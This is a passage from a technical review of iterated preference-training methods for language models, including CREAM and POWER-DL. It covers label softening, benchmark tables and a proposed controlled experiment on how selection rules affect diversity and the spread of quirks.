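where h is the logarithm of the change in the odds, as before. With β at 0.1 and C at 0.73, the target is to multiply the odds by about 21,000. At a C of 0.92, it is about 40 billion. The targets are finite but very distant, so in practice the softer label mostly weakens each step.

C is also a single number for the whole dataset. A pair of nearly equal answers gets the same label as a pair with a large gap, so this version of CREAM doesn't turn DPO into a score-proportional rule. It is more like IPO, which also sets the same target for every pair.

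The method did improve accuracy. The table gives the average on five tests, four of them multiple-choice and one of school mathematics.

| Method | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 | Llama 2, round 1 | Llama 2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 81.0% | 80.7% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| With a simple penalty for large changes | 81.0% | 81.8% | 48.4% | 48.1% |
| CREAM | 81.7% | 83.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |

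Llama 2 had scored 49.4 per cent before the rounds, so ordinary self-rewarding made it much worse. The simple penalty used no information about which labels were reliable, but it prevented most of that damage and recovered 8.0 of the 10.4 points between ordinary self-rewarding and CREAM. Much of CREAM's benefit for the weaker model may therefore come from training less aggressively.

Checking for consistency is also a poor way to detect a model's quirks. When two successive models disagree about two equally good answers, it is sensible to trust the label less. But if both models favor long answers, they will both rank the longer one higher, and CREAM will treat the label as reliable. The method also raises its own consistency rate, because a model that changes less from round to round agrees more often with its predecessor. When Wang, He and colleagues compared Llama 2's rankings with those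 of an external reward model instead of its predecessor's, accuracy in the first round rose on four of the five tests. The comparison seems to have exposed errors that the model shared with its predecessor.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, begin with a different kind of error, which arises when people compare two answers only once. The answer whose reward is one point lower still wins 27 per cent of these comparisons. They construct small examples in which DPO, IPO and other methods have at least about a 10 per cent chance of producing a clearly worse model, regardless of the size of the dataset or the penalty used.

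Their remedy is to let the labels change during training. A label l starts at 1 and moves towards the model's own current estimate that the chosen answer is better. Consider a pair in isolation, and let d be the difference between the two answers' logits. If every comparison favours the chosen answer, then

$$
\frac{dd}{dt} = \alpha\mu\,[\,l-\sigma(d)\,], \qquad \frac{dl}{dt} = -\gamma\,[\,l-\sigma(d)\,]
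$$

where α is the learning rate, μ is the share of the data that consists of this comparison, and γ sets how fast labels change. The quantity γd + αμl therefore stays constant. Since l starts at 1 and never reaches zero, d can rise by at most αμ/γ. Even a hard label can no longer push two answers apart for ever, and a comparison that appears rarely has little influence.

In text data almost every pair is unique, so μ is nearly the same for all of them, and the theory doesn't show which labels will lose influence. Presumably a pair keeps its influence if many other pairs change the shared weights in the same direction, which would again protect a consistent quirk. A fixed reward model's comparisons also involve no chance, so this kind of randomness can affect self-labelled pairs only through the data that trained the reward model.

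Rashidinejad and Tian's POWER-DL combines dynamic labels with a new loss that divides log-probabilities by answer length and partly trains the model to imitate the chosen answers. In single-round tests on Llama 3 8B, the new loss brought most of the improvement over DPO for base models with little prior training. Dynamic labels added 2.0 to 3.6 points to the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 across four settings.

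They also ran three rounds, using a fixed reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers. Each round used a third of the prompts.

| Method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 33.4% | 40.0% | 42.2% | 42.4% |
| SimPO, a variant without a reference model | 33.4% | 38.9% | 41.2% | 42.0% |
| POWER-DL | 33.4% | 41.4% | 43.5% | 46.6% |

DPO had almost stopped improving by the third round, while POWER-DL gained another three points. That would be consistent with POWER-DL using up variation more slowly, but Rashidinejad and Tian didn't measure diversity. The three-round test also didn't include the new loss with ordinary labels, so we can't attribute the difference to the dynamic labels.

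A single round on all the prompts did even better by this measure, with 44.2 per cent for DPO and 49.0 per cent for POWER-DL. On Arena-Hard, also judged by a language model, one round and three rounds scored about the same. Repeated selection on fresh samples therefore doesn't always beat training once on more prompts.

### A direct comparison of selection rules

None of these experiments compares rank-based with score-proportional selection while holding everything else fixed. DivPO and EVOL-RL add a preference for rare answers, POWER-DL changes the loss, and CREAM softens every label by the same amount. The two ordinary loops in *DIVE* differ in both the number of pairs and the number of answers.

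A cleaner experiment would start many copies of one model with the same prompts and one frozen reward model. Every copy would train on one pair per prompt in each round, for perhaps six rounds, and sample at a temperature of 1 without excluding any tokens. The researchers would then vary one thing at a time:

- **The labels.** Some copies get hard labels. Others get the win probability that the reward model's scores imply, so that a narrow win counts for less than a wide one.
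- **The number of answers.** All copies write 64 answers per prompt, but the pair comes from the best and worst of 4, 16 or 64 of them. The cost of sampling and the number of pairs stay the same.
- **The size of the gaps.** The researchers stretch the differences between scores without changing their order.

Stretching the gaps is a useful check because it can't change the hard labels or which answers are best and worst. Copies trained on hard labels should therefore behave the same with or without stretching, apart from random variation, but copies trained on win probabilities should lose variety faster when the gaps are wider.

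Hard labels also apply stronger selection pressure, so a direct comparison would mix the effect of the selection rule with the effect of its strength. The researchers could set β separately for each kind of label so that the average score rises equally in the first round, then compare diversity both after equal numbers of rounds and at equal scores. They would also need the control that picks the chosen answer in each pair at random. If the control lost almost as much diversity as the other runs, the choice of rule could explain only a small part of the loss.

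The same runs could test how quirks spread if the researchers added a small bonus to the score for a harmless habit, such as ending with a question. Under hard labels, the habit should spread faster each round as the answers become equally good, until most answers have it. With win probabilities and a fixed β, its early growth should stay roughly steady.
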